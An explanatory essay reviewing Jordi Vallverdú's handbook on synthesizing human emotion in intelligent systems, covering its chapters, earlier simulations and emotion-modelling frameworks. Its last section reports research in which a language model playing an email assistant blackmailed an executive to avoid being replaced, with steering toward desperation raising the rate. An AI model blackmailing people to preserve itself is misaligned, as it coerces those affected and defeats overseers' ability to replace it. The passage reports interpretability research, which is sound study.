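# Jordi Vallverdú's Handbook of Research on Synthesizing Human Emotion in Intelligent Systems and Robotics

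## What is the handbook, and how does it differ from the one of 2009?

Jordi Vallverdú's *Handbook of Research on Synthesizing Human Emotion in Intelligent Systems and Robotics* is a collection of research chapters about modelling human emotion and building something with a similar function into software and robots. Vallverdú teaches the philosophy and history of science and computing at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. IGI Global, an academic publisher in Hershey, Pennsylvania, released the book in November 2014 with a 2015 copyright date. It has 426 pages and belongs to the series Advances in Computational Intelligence and Robotics.

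IGI Global says the book aims to provide "a solid framework for taking human-robot interaction closer to its full potential". Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots communicate and act together. The publisher intended the book for students and for researchers in artificial emotions, artificial intelligence, computing, robotics, philosophy and psychology, though at $245 for the hardcover, most would probably read it through a library. The contents are broader than the stated aim, since a good part of the book doesn't involve robots. For example, one team works on brain signals, and another contribution is a case study of literary texts. Like most edited volumes, the book is also less unified than the word "framework" suggests, because its contributors work from quite different theories of emotion.

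### The basic terms

The wider field is affective computing, the study of computers that recognise, express, model or respond to emotion. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) proposed giving computers the ability to recognise and express emotions, and in some cases to "have" them (the quotation marks are Picard's).

Suppose a robot carries meal trays down the corridor of a care home, and a resident frowns as it comes near. The robot's camera records the face, and a program assigns a high probability to "annoyed". This step is called emotion recognition, which means inferring a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, movement or brain activity. The inference can be wrong, because the resident may be squinting at a bright window.

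Suppose next that the software stores a caution level between 0 and 1, and raises it from 0.2 to 0.7 when it detects an annoyed face nearby. This is a simple form of emotion generation, the process by which events, goals and bodily states produce an emotion in a person or a model. The raised caution is a synthetic emotion, a state that engineers build into a machine to serve some of the functions of emotion in animals, whether or not the machine feels anything. At 0.7, the motors run at half speed and the camera stays on the resident instead of scanning the doorways. These are emotion effects, the changes an emotion makes to attention, memory, decisions, expression and action.

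Expression is on that list, but it needs separate treatment because designers can fake it. The tray robot could turn on an amber light whenever its caution rises, but it could also play a recorded apology to everyone it meets, with no internal state behind the words. A robot could also slow down because of its caution without showing anyone why.

The robot in the example could stand at 0.7 without feeling anything, and measuring its speed would not show whether it does. IGI Global blurs the distinction between behaviour and feeling in its flyer by claiming that machines able "to experience and interpret emotions" perform better in complex environments. The flyer contains no evidence for this, and "experience" is a strong word for a state variable that alters a robot's behaviour. Vallverdú is more careful in Lifeboat's profile *Professor Jordi Vallverdú*, where he calls emotions action regulators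 and suggests, by analogy with natural evolution, that the feeling of an emotion may be an emergent property of a complex system, meaning one that the whole has but its parts lack. This conjecture allows for a tray robot that feels nothing and a far more complicated machine that does feel.

### Contents and contributors

ProtoView Book Abstracts, a service that summarises new books, divides the contents into four areas. Two of them are the modelling of emotions and "the body as a space for emotions". The others deal with recognising and implementing emotions, and with newer developments in the field. The phrase about the body refers to embodiment, the dependence of thought and emotion on having a body that senses and acts in a physical and social world. For the tray robot, embodiment might mean letting a low battery or an overheated motor affect its caution, as the frown does.

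ProtoView does not match chapters to areas, and the chapters' subjects are not a reliable way to infer the match. For example, *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers* (Lim and Okuno, 2015) describes MEI, a robot that develops emotional categories through contact with a human caregiver. This chapter could plausibly go under any of the four areas.

The *Handbook of Research on Synthesizing Human Emotion in Intelligent Systems and Robotics* has at least nineteen chapters and probably no more than twenty. The nineteenth, Galliott's *Military Robotics and Emotion*, is about whether fighting through unmanned systems weakens moral restraint in war. ScienceGate, an index of academic publications, lists twenty documents for the book, and the extra one may be another chapter or a piece of front matter.

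According to ProtoView, the contributors include computer scientists, information scientists, philosophers of science and linguists. The ten abstracts on ScienceGate show this mixture. Eva Hudlicka proposes a common framework for designing computer models of emotion because she finds current practice ad hoc. Ebrahim Oshni Alvandi treats emotion as a kind of information processing, while M.G. Sánchez-Escribano, Carlos Herrera and Ricardo Sanz treat it as a major source of the feedback loops that maintain well-being. Diana Arellano, Javier Varona and Francisco Perales note that a smile can be happy or embarrassed depending on the circumstances, so they give virtual characters a formal description of their context to make the characters' reactions more believable.

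Other contributors worked with hardware or with people. Saurabh Singh, Shashi Shekhar Jha and Shivashankar Nair built a robot that stores memories of very good and very bad events and uses them when a similar situation arises. Reshma Kar, Amit Konar and Aruna Chakraborty try to tell real emotion from pretence with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. O. Can Görür and Aydan Erkmen use a mobile robot's movements to change a person's mood and then their intentions. J. Lindblom and B. Alenljung wrote *Socially Embodied Human-Robot Interaction*, on how a robot's body affects the experience of the person interacting with it.

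In the fourth chapter, *Emotions and Social Evolution*, Casacuberta and Vallverdú present their TPR simulations, which are computer models of emotion and social interaction. They described one version of TPR in an earlier handbook that they edited together.

### The 2009 handbook

The *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics* (Vallverdú and Casacuberta, 2009) covers many of the same topics at greater length and has the same publisher. David Casacuberta is a philosopher of science at Vallverdú's university.

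| | 2009 handbook | 2015 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Jordi Vallverdú and David Casacuberta | Jordi Vallverdú |
| Release | May 2009 | November 2014 |
| Length | 598 pages | 426 pages |
| Chapters | 24 | 19 or 20 |
| Divisions | Recognizing emotions; emotional social robots; philosophical questions; modelling emotions; applied artificial emotions; ambient emotion | Modeling emotions; the body as a space for emotions; emotional recognition and implementation; recent trends in synthetic emotions |

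Modelling was the largest section in 2009, with six of the 24 chapters, and the new handbook keeps that heading. It also keeps recognition, now combined with implementation. It drops the headings for social robots, philosophical questions, applications and ambient emotion. "Ambient" refers to technology spread through a person's surroundings, such as a room that responds to the people in it. The new handbook adds headings for the body and "recent trends".

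Headings are a crude measure, though, because a subject can continue after its heading is dropped. Social robots appear throughout the 2015 book. Francis and colleagues wrote about emotional memory and adaptive personalities in 2009, and Singh, Jha and Nair also covered emotional memory in 2015. Adi's 2009 theory of emotions used the roots of Arabic words, and the later book also deals with language, in a case study of literary texts. The most direct link is between TPR 2.0, chapter 23 of the earlier volume, and Casacuberta and Vallverdú's 2015 chapter. In 2009 the two editors described an ambient system with simple proto-emotions that responded to a user's actions. By 2015 they were using their simulations to study how emotion and social life evolve together.

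Ethics also appears in both handbooks, but the focus changed. Gomila's 2009 chapter was about moral emotions for autonomous agents, with the fear of an "evil robot" that escapes control in the background. Galliott's chapter is mostly about the emotions of the people who operate the machines.

Several subjects look new. The 2009 section on recognition covered a robotic head, music and facial expressions, but had no obvious forerunner to the EEG study of real and pretended emotion. The caregiver experiments, Görür and Erkmen's attempt to redirect people's intentions, and the chapter on war also look new. The 2009 contributors offered separate models of surprise, of anger and fear, and of commitment, whereas Hudlicka proposes a way to compare such models and build them from common parts.

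It is harder to tell which subjects Vallverdú dropped, because abstracts and listings describe only about twelve of the 2015 chapters. None of those chapters covers music or the economics of hyperinflation, which Cipresso and colleagues had modelled with emotional agents. None covers teaching software, on which Psycharis and Gorga had each written a chapter, or gender, which García-Ordaz and colleagues had examined. Nor do any cover the subject of Shah's chapter, the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human in conversation. The remaining chapters may cover one or two of these subjects.

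Vallverdú and Casacuberta's 2009 preface was more ambitious than IGI Global's flyer for the later volume. Besides better applications, they hoped that synthetic emotions would let neuroscientists and psychologists test their models "in silicon", and might even prompt philosophers to reconsider the reality of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The flyer mentions neither theory-testing nor qualia, but this is weak evidence that their views changed, since a flyer is sales copy and their 2015 chapter still defends simulation as a source of knowledge.

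Few authors from the 2009 handbook seem to have contributed to the 2015 one. Among the authors recorded for eleven of the 2015 chapters, only Vallverdú and Casacuberta are also named in the 2009 preface. They shortened many author lists in that preface to a first surname and "et al.", so it may leave out one or two co-authors who returned.

The 2015 handbook is best described as a separate successor to the 2009 volume, with its own title, new chapters and almost entirely new contributors. Neither IGI Global nor the library cataloguers present it as an update or a new edition. The flyer mentions the earlier handbook only in a biographical note, as Vallverdú's "last book". That description was out of date by November 2014, and the same note accompanies the 2009 volume on IGI Global's website.

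### Between the two handbooks, and after

The book that made the note out of date is Vallverdú's (2012) *Creating Synthetic Emotions through Technological and Robotic Advancements*, a collection of nine chapters. They include one by Joost Broekens on modelling the experience of emotion and one by Tatsuya Nomura and Kazuma Saeki on a Japanese experiment with polite robots. Huma Shah, who had written on the Loebner Prize in 2009, wrote a chapter with Vallverdú and Casacuberta on another chatbot contest as a test-bed for synthetic emotions. At 168 pages, the book is well under half the length of either handbook.

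Vallverdú was also editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions*, also published by IGI Global, which covers the generation, expression and use of synthetic emotions in agents, robots and other devices. In its first issue, Gunes and Pantic (2010) surveyed methods that track a person's emotion on continuous scales using images, sound, touch and brain waves. Their chapter in the 2012 collection covers the same subject, which suggests that Vallverdú drew on the journal for at least part of that book. The journal may also have helped him find new contributors for the second handbook, though that is a guess.

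There is little evidence of how readers received the 2015 volume. ProtoView's abstract describes the book without judging it. ScienceGate's entry gives an h-index of 3, meaning that three of the twenty documents have at least three citations each in that index, but fewer than four have at least four. That is modest for a book of this size, although a single heavily cited chapter would hardly affect the h-index. IGI Global reprinted one chapter, "Emotions and Social Evolution" (Casacuberta and Vallverdú, 2016), in a large compilation on psychology and mental health, but a publisher's reuse of its own material is weak evidence of outside demand. Dylan Evans of University College Cork called the 2009 handbook a "timely snapshot" of a young field, though this was an endorsement on IGI Global's own page for the book, not a review.

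Only the abstracts, short previews and some lists of key terms are free to read. The full chapters are paywalled, and Galliott's chapter has a list price of $37.50.

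## Why do Vallverdú and Casacuberta think machines need emotions?

Casacuberta and Vallverdú begin "Emotions and Social Evolution", the fourth chapter of the 2015 handbook, by asking why we need artificial emotions. They reject an older view of the mind in which intelligence grows with the brain, symbolic thought is the brain's highest ability, and emotion is noise that a good thinker keeps to a minimum.

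They think this is wrong in several ways. The body's shape limits and directs thought, so thinking doesn't happen only in the brain. People also think with things outside their heads, such as written notes and diagrams. Most importantly for the chapter, emotions play a "determinant role" in cognition, and Vallverdú and Casacuberta believe this is true of every cognitive system that natural evolution has produced.

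AI researchers have borrowed a lot from biology, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and swarms, but Casacuberta and Vallverdú say the presence of emotions in this work is "close to zero". They make exceptions for affective computing and social robotics, which they think exist only because some machines have to deal with people directly. They also call the omission of emotions from most simulations in economics and the social sciences "absurd and shocking". They argue that people don't run a cost-benefit analysis before each daily activity, but act on their existing ideas about the world and their emotional state.

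Vallverdú and Casacuberta conclude that designers need to build emotions into systems that make decisions under "complex, dynamic and fuzzy conditions", and that emotional mechanisms explain the bonds that create societies. The first claim is about engineering and the second is about human history, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other.

### The argument from brain damage

The engineering claim relies heavily on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Casacuberta and Vallverdú (2010) set out the argument more fully in *Emociones sintéticas*, an article in Spanish. Damasio studied people whose memory and reasoning were intact despite damage to the prefrontal lobe. One office worker would start a letter, get up two minutes later to tidy the filing cabinet, make a phone call, and then give up on a report before finishing the first page. According to Casacuberta and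 Vallverdú, the worker had no emotions to supply motivation, and so couldn't tell which task mattered most.

In Damasio's model, the options in a decision come to mind as images coloured by emotion. The 2010 article gives the example of someone deciding how to get to the theatre. The thought of driving brings back the stress of a twenty-minute search for parking, and the thought of the metro brings back boredom. These feelings help the person pick out the relevant facts and choose.

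Vallverdú and Casacuberta define emotions as processes that readjust our goals and plans according to our values. Suppose you are crossing the street to buy a record when a driver runs a red light. Fear moves survival to the top of your list of goals, and your body jumps out of the way.

However, a delivery robot could do the same with an ordinary interrupt, a rule that suspends the current task when a sensor detects a collision course. If an interrupt counts as an emotion, the claim that machines need emotions is true but not very informative, because engineers have used interrupts for decades. If it doesn't count, Casacuberta and Vallverdú need to show what an emotion would add. Damasio's patients are evidence that human brains depend on emotion to set priorities, but a machine might set them another way.

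Some examples in the 2010 article seem to weaken Vallverdú and Casacuberta's claim that machines need emotions. They call the chess computer Deep Blue unbeatable. They also praise a robot built by Ross King and Stephen Oliver that forms hypotheses about genetics, designs and runs experiments, and revises its theories, and they explain its success without mentioning emotions. Vallverdú and Casacuberta could reasonably reply that chess and laboratory work are orderly compared with a busy street. But that would limit their claim to certain environments, and they would still need to compare machines with and without emotions there.

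### From The Panic Room to The Game of Emotions

Their own simulations could have provided such a comparison. The first was The Panic Room (TPR), which they wrote in Python and described in 2008. The agent in TPR is a simulated "intelligent" environment with sensors that has to detect a dangerous event and react to it.

TPR labels each sensor signal as negative or positive. The label affects how the system processes later signals and can trigger a response to danger. To take an invented example, a sudden rise in temperature might get a negative label, so the system would give more weight to the next smoke reading and open the doors. Casacuberta and Vallverdú call the two states protoemotions and identify them with pain and pleasure. They chose only two because they wanted to start with very simple reactions and add complexity later. This approach follows the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who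 argued that intelligence emerges from a system's contact with the world through its sensors.

The responses in TPR are "hardwired", which the glossary defines as embedded in a system's physical structure and not simulated by software. By that definition, a Python program can only imitate hardwiring.

The second version, TPR 2.0, seems to have first appeared in the handbook, where Vallverdú and Casacuberta (2009) present it in *Modelling Hardwired Synthetic Emotions* as a new development of the earlier project. They rewrote the simulation in the programming language Processing, with a better visual display and a database of the paths taken inside it, including paths generated by people. They also gave the system a small memory, as a step from fixed reactions towards learning from experience.

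The Game of Emotions (GOE), which came next, was designed to study how complex emotions could emerge from the two protoemotions. It uses genetic algorithms, which copy the more successful candidates in a population, with random changes, over many generations.

This step matters for the 2015 chapter because its authors concede that pleasure and pain alone can't explain cooperation, shame, guilt or pride. They think people must also be able to understand one another's feelings through gestures, tone of voice and gaze. They credit this ability to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells contribute to empathy.

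In the published summaries, Vallverdú and Casacuberta call TPR's early results "interesting" and "successful" but give no figures and mention no comparison with a plain alarm that uses the same sensors. For GOE, they describe the method and purpose but don't name any emotion that emerged. According to its abstract, Casacuberta and Vallverdú's 2015 chapter reviews the three simulations, then defines the elements of a further model and sketches its basic control algorithm.

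That model doesn't seem to have got much further in Vallverdú and Casacuberta's *A Computational, Cognitive, and Situated Framework for Emotional Social Simulations* (2017). The abstract again offers a "basic sketch" of the algorithm, and much of the argument repeats the chapter almost word for word. The main addition is a biological account that traces the link between emotion and social life to neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine adjust the activity of many neurons at once.

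### Metanorms

The chapter's list of key terms includes "metanorms", an idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If the norm is not to cheat, the metanorm is to punish anyone who sees cheating and lets it go. Casacuberta and Vallverdú define the term without giving any payoffs, so the numbers below are Axelrod's and may have no counterpart in their model. These numbers come from Galan and Izquierdo (2005), who rebuilt Axelrod's simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

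Twenty agents play, and in each round every agent gets one chance to break the norm, or defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other agents loses 1. An agent who punishes another loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9, whether the punishment is for defecting or for failing to punish.

Suppose only Ana defects in one round, and only Bruno and Carla see her do it. Bruno punishes Ana, but Carla does nothing. Under the metanorm, Bruno then punishes Carla as well.

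| | No punishment | Bruno punishes Ana | Bruno also punishes Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| Bruno | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Each of the other 17 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without the metanorm, Carla finishes 2 points ahead of Bruno, because he gave up points to enforce the norm and she didn't. Successful agents leave more copies of themselves in Axelrod's model, so over time agents like Carla replace agents like Bruno and punishment dies out. With the metanorm, Carla finishes 5 points behind Bruno.

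The metanorm works only if other agents are likely enough to catch Carla. She would lose 2 points by punishing Ana, or 9 points for each agent who punishes her for doing nothing. She loses fewer points by doing nothing whenever the average number of agents she expects to punish her is below 2/9, or about 0.22.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm usually collapsed in the long run. Once almost everyone obeys, the few remaining defections are ones that agents are very unlikely to see. An agent who does see one can safely leave it unpunished, because the others are just as unlikely to notice. Agents gradually stop punishing, and then start defecting.

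Small changes also reversed Axelrod's result. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the payoffs for punishing non-punishers to a tenth. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost every run, because agents defected more often and so had more occasions to enforce the metanorm.

Axelrod's agents have no emotions, only a number for boldness and another for vengefulness. Casacuberta and Vallverdú might want to add anger, which could explain why Bruno gives up 2 points to punish Ana, and guilt, which could have stopped Ana from defecting. Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon did something similar in *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour*. They used functional versions of gratitude and anger, and got cooperation from agents that acted only on their current emotional state.

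Work like this also makes "close to zero" look like an exaggeration. In *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control*, Scheutz simulated how states like hunger and fear affect whole societies of agents. Casacuberta and Vallverdú cite automata called "affectons", which model emotional interactions, in their 2010 article, and their 2009 handbook included work by Cipresso and colleagues that used emotional agents to study hyperinflation. Their more cautious claim that most social simulations lack emotions may well be right.

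### What a simulation can establish

Agents cooperated without emotions in Axelrod's simulations, at least for a while, and because of emotions in Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' simulations. Both mechanisms could explain cooperation, but neither simulation can show which one operated in early human societies. To find out, researchers would need evidence about actual people, such as whether anger predicts who accepts a loss to punish a cheat.

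In *What are Simulations?*, Vallverdú (2014) argues that simulations are "true experiments" and as good a source of knowledge as any other kind of model. He points out that no one has direct access to reality, so scientists who check a simulation against an observation are comparing it with another representation, which also picks out some features and ignores the rest. Ordinary experiments also can't address some questions, such as how the universe began.

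He also considers the objection that a real object can behave independently of the theory, while a simulated object is already part of a model. He replies that experimenters mostly notice the characteristics that fit their theories, and that objects seem to behave unexpectedly only rarely, when a whole scientific framework is under threat.

This reply isn't convincing. Experiments often contradict their designers' expectations without any scientific revolution, and this is a large part of their value. Vallverdú is right that an observation is selective, but it can still prove a model wrong. He also accepts that a model can explain the data and still be false, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models of the heavens both were.

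He does set standards for a good model, including robustness and transparency. Galan and Izquierdo's results show that Axelrod's model is not robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* similarly cautions that simulation results are "not automatically reliable" and that deciding which ones to trust takes a lot of work. Simulations are still useful for studying emotion, because they can show that a proposed mechanism is sufficient or that a theory has consequences its author missed.

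### Function or feeling?

The 2015 chapter's claim about machines is mostly about function. Its glossary describes emotions as "informational data" that an entity adds to objects as a personal meaning. The tray robot's caution level would count as an emotion under this definition, so the chapter's argument doesn't support the flyer's phrase about machines that "experience" emotions.

Vallverdú and Casacuberta are also interested in feeling. In the 2010 article they write that an emotion always comes with a sensation. If two people run from danger, one in panic and the other calm, only the first is afraid. For practical projects, though, they consider it irrelevant whether the computer feels anything. In their view, Kismet, an MIT robot face that responds to people with expressions and sounds, only simulates emotions, but people still find it more pleasant to deal with than a cold machine.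 To build a machine that truly has emotions, engineers would first have to solve hard problems about consciousness.

They then conclude that simulation is not enough, and call for artificial systems that have pain or pleasure. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a computer that simulates a storm without getting wet. The example is consistent with Vallverdú's defence of simulation, since the computer can still teach us about storms. But it also applies to TPR, whose "pain" is a label on a signal. Vallverdú and Casacuberta's 2009 glossary allows for this by reserving "synthetic emotion" for states with all the core properties of biological emotions, while requiring only some of them for a protoemotion.

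### Vallverdú's later work

In *New Friends 4.0, emotional affordances for human-robot interaction*, a short article for his university's research magazine, Vallverdú (2017) argues that robots will take over many human jobs and need emotions to support people rather than threaten them. He also wants artificial cognitive systems modelled on living things to have emotions.

He worked on such systems with researchers at Kazan Federal University. According to UABDivulga (2019), the team simulated dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, three chemicals that carry signals in the brain. In the model they used, the Lövheim cube, different combinations of these chemicals produce different basic emotions. This gives the machine a wider range of states than TPR's positive and negative labels, and ties those states more closely to biology.

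*Emotional machines*, a 2019 editorial that Vallverdú co-wrote, takes a more abstract view. It describes emotions as heuristics, or mental shortcuts, for "summarising, focusing and prioritising cognitive tasks". It also treats embodiment as optional, a clear change from TPR's bottom-up approach, which began with the sensors. Vallverdú and his co-authors expect robots to develop emotional states of their own but don't discuss whether the robots would feel them.

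## How do the contributors model emotion inside a machine?

In her chapter, the computer scientist Eva Hudlicka complains that readers can't tell what a paper on "emotion modeling" will cover. It might be about how to draw a frown, how to make a synthetic voice sound sad, how a tutoring program should track a student's mood, or how fear should change a decision. Modellers use "emotion" just as loosely, applying it also to moods, attitudes and states such as confusion, which psychologists often don't count as emotions. Hudlicka thinks this vagueness makes it hard to compare models or reuse parts of them, so designers keep improvising.

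Hudlicka's solution is to treat emotion models as models of two processes, emotion generation and emotion effects, and to list the computational tasks each involves. She had already proposed this in *Guidelines for Designing Computational Models of Emotions* (Hudlicka, 2011). The tasks in the table come from her introduction to *Emotion Modeling* (Bosse, Broekens and colleagues, 2014), which refers readers to the handbook chapter for more detail.

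| | Emotion generation | Emotion effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Which events produce which emotions | Which emotions produce which changes in thought, expression and action |
| Strength | How intense each emotion is | How large each effect is |
| Time | How the emotion decays | How the effects change as it decays |
| Several at once | How to combine emotions that arise together | How to combine their effects |
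| Earlier states | How to combine a new emotion with existing emotions and moods | How to combine new effects with lingering ones |
| Individual differences | | How effects vary with intensity and personality |
| Coordination | | How to keep face, voice and movement consistent |

The generation column covers only cognitive appraisal, the evaluation of a situation against an agent's goals, needs and preferences. Most modellers use the OCC theory of appraisal, which Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988. It sorts the triggers of emotion into events, other agents' actions, and objects. Hudlicka points out that OCC was meant to help a system reason about other agents' emotions and doesn't describe the effects of emotions. Modellers who rely on it alone therefore have to improvise those effects.

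### A robot with a blocked path

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring medicine to a ward by ten o'clock, and a trolley blocks the corridor. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The robot's planner had estimated a 90% chance of arriving on time, and it now estimates 40%. The designer has set the importance of punctuality at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple appraisal rule multiplies the importance of the goal by the loss in probability:

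0.8 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4

The software labels the result "frustration", with an intensity of 0.4.

The robot also has 0.3 of frustration left over from an earlier obstacle, so the designer needs a rule for combining it with the 0.4 from the trolley. Adding them gives 0.7, while keeping only the larger one gives 0.4. If the robot looks for another route whenever its frustration is above 0.6, it will turn round under the first rule and wait behind the trolley under the second.

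Decay might also make the robot abandon its detour halfway and go back to waiting. If frustration halves every ten seconds, it falls from 0.7 to 0.35 in that time. The designer could prevent this by making the emotion's effect on behavior last longer than the emotion itself.

The appraisal could also produce a different emotion. If a nurse left the trolley there, the software might classify this as a blameworthy act. Van der Ham and colleagues, contributors to Bosse and colleagues' volume, make a dominant agent respond to such an act with anger and a submissive one with sadness.

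The robot would behave identically if the designer renamed the "frustration" variable "delay cost". Hudlicka acknowledges this problem in her 2014 introduction, where she writes that designers often neglect to ask whether they need a full emotion model or only one of the functions that emotion serves in animals.

### Objections to the framework

Hudlicka's 2011 article drew five responses, published together as *Invited Commentaries* (Becker-Asano, Cañamero and colleagues, 2011). In *Computational Affective Science*, Broekens praises her overview of the options but argues that too little experimental data exists to choose among many of them on psychological grounds. One of his examples is how to mix emotions, the choice that decided whether the delivery robot turned round. Another is the order in which a program works through OCC's tree of questions, since a different order can change which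 emotion arises first.

Broekens also wants separate guidelines for models meant to explain human emotion. Their designers should start from a hypothesis that matters to psychologists and include as few mechanisms as possible. They should investigate strange behaviour before dismissing it as a bug, and compare their findings with experiments on people.

Becker-Asano, in *On Guiding the Design of an Ill-Defined Phenomenon*, doubts that anyone knows enough about emotion to write a technical how-to guide, and would rather see researchers try more alternatives. He also notes that Hudlicka's text counts emotions and moods as "affective states" but her diagram doesn't. This inconsistency is minor because, as he says, her classification doesn't affect her guidelines. More seriously, he argues that the field needs a useful method for evaluating different architectures.

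Hudlicka's 2014 introduction addresses several of these points, though not as a direct reply. She separates research models, meant to explain emotion in animals and people, from applied models, meant to make a character or robot more effective. She warns that building a research model from independent modules may be a mistake, because evolution produced tangled systems whose parts do several jobs. She also calls for benchmark problems and more validation.

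She concedes, however, that building detailed architectures is far easier than finding out whether the mind contains anything similar, and that only practice will show whether her list of tasks is adequate. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist. A designer can use it to notice that a model leaves out decay, but not to determine which decay rule is right.

### Emotional memories in a robot

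Of the handbook's other models, the one Singh, Jha and Nair present in *On Realizing Emotional Memories* was run on a real robot. Each emotion has its own small program, or "emotion agent", which calculates the intensity of that emotion. Positive agents stimulate one another and suppress negative ones, while negative agents stimulate one another and suppress positive ones. Each agent also has an "emotion resource", a quantity that regulates how much emotion it can generate.

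Nair had worked on an earlier version with other colleagues. In *On Realizing a Multi-Agent Emotion Engine* (Nair, Godfrey and Kim, 2011), sensor readings drive the agents, whose resources refill over time. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the obstacle is close" can be partly true, controls the refilling and the sampling of the environment. The sampling also depends on an effect the researchers compare to adrenaline. They used three emotions to control a robot's movement along a path.

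In Hudlicka's terms, stimulation and suppression are a way of combining emotions that arise together. The handbook chapter adds an effect on memory, so that the robot seeks situations that resemble its very good memories and avoids those that resemble its very bad ones. For example, a robot that once got badly stuck on a rug might go around similar rugs.

Storing only the extremes keeps the number of memories small, but a freak accident could make the robot avoid a useful route. The robot might also never store a memory of a route that is slightly bad every day.

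Singh and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a robot, and they report that the results "validate the working of these memories". Their abstract gives no success rates and mentions no comparison with a robot that lacks emotional memories. That comparison would matter because ordinary reinforcement learning also teaches a robot to repeat actions that turned out well, without any emotion agents. In *When Robots Weep*, Velásquez had already described emotional memories that bias decisions, as part of a control system for a robotic pet.

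Singh, Jha and Nair quote a definition of emotion that is much broader than their model. The definition includes feelings of pleasure and displeasure, and bodily changes that nerves and hormones cause. Their emotion agents cover only the causes of emotion and its influence on behaviour.

### Context, feedback and symbols

Arellano, Varona and Perales want a virtual character's smile to fit the circumstances, so they focus on the information used to generate its emotions. They represent the character and the events around it with ontologies, structured descriptions of concepts and the relations between them.

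Suppose a character called Maya spills her coffee. An ontology could record that Maya *caused* the spill, that Tom *saw* it, that Tom *is* Maya's new boss, and that Maya *wants* to impress him. A program could infer from these facts that an embarrassed smile is appropriate. If Maya is alone, the same spill might produce an amused smile or none.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to write these facts and rules. Hudlicka writes in a 2014 introduction that each new area of application requires a lot of this knowledge engineering. The abstract in Vallverdú's handbook says that the ontologies make responses more believable, but it doesn't mention a test with viewers. It describes a formal representation without saying how much of it ran in a working character.

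Sánchez-Escribano, Herrera and Sanz propose a feedback model in which an emotion consists of a stimulus's effects and the relationships among them. This exposes a weakness in Hudlicka's division, which places generation before the emotion and effects after it. If frustration made the delivery robot drive faster, it would use more battery power, and a low battery might then increase its frustration. Hudlicka acknowledges such interactions, but she lists the two processes separately.

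Alvandi's information-processing model is also theoretical. It uses a pragmatic notion of information, which roughly means that a signal's importance depends on its use to the receiver. A raised voice, for example, would count differently at a football match than in a library. Memory and a set of "control parameters" influence how the system processes its surroundings, but the abstract doesn't describe a working program.

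The chapter on literary texts proposes a framework intended to accommodate any theory of emotion. It builds this framework from three pairs of opposing symbols, or archetypes, drawn from Carl Jung's analytic psychology and from anthropologists' accounts of myth. The symbols interact in a formal model meant to mimic human emotional processes.

The same authors propose an automatic method for recognising metaphors and finding the symbols in literature. They call the model illustrative and say it needs more research, especially from the human sciences. Even if the method worked, it would show only that the symbols are common in literature. Showing that the symbols also organise people's emotions would require evidence from psychology.

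### Emotion representations in language models

The designers of all these models decided in advance which emotional states to include and what should trigger them. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, acquire representations of emotion that no one designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

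Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. They called each result an "emotion vector" and used it to measure how strongly other passages activated that emotion concept.

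The vectors responded to meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation of the "terrified" vector rose. Arellano, Varona and Perales want their ontologies to be sensitive to context in this way.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations as it ran. They measured its preferences among 64 activities using Elo, the chess rating system. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

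In another test, the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of the model did this in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that increasing desperation while suppressing calm raised the rate to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero.

These experiments cover several of Hudlicka's tasks, including the mappings from events to emotions and from emotions to effects. The biggest difference from the hand-designed models is how emotion persists. The delivery robot stores its frustration as a number that remains until it decays. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state for the assistant. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The model may still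 recover earlier emotions from previous text.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross judge the results by two functions of emotion, interpreting situations and reorganising how the mind works in response, which closely match Hudlicka's division. They see partial evidence of interpretation, but object that the vectors are too uniform, because brain studies find that the same emotion can involve different patterns of activity on different occasions. The handbook's models would do even worse by this standard, since a variable named "fear" has the same form every time.

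Goldenberg and Gross also argue that the vectors change what the model writes without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or changing its motivation. They point out that the structure of each computation is fixed. But attention can still shift within a fixed structure, because the weight a language model of this type gives to each earlier word depends on the current activations. Researchers could measure whether desperation narrows attention.

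*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that an emotion vector can influence a model's output just because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text. To show that the model has an emotion of its own, researchers would need to find internal structure that tracks the model's own history and circumstances, beyond what it learned about human emotions.

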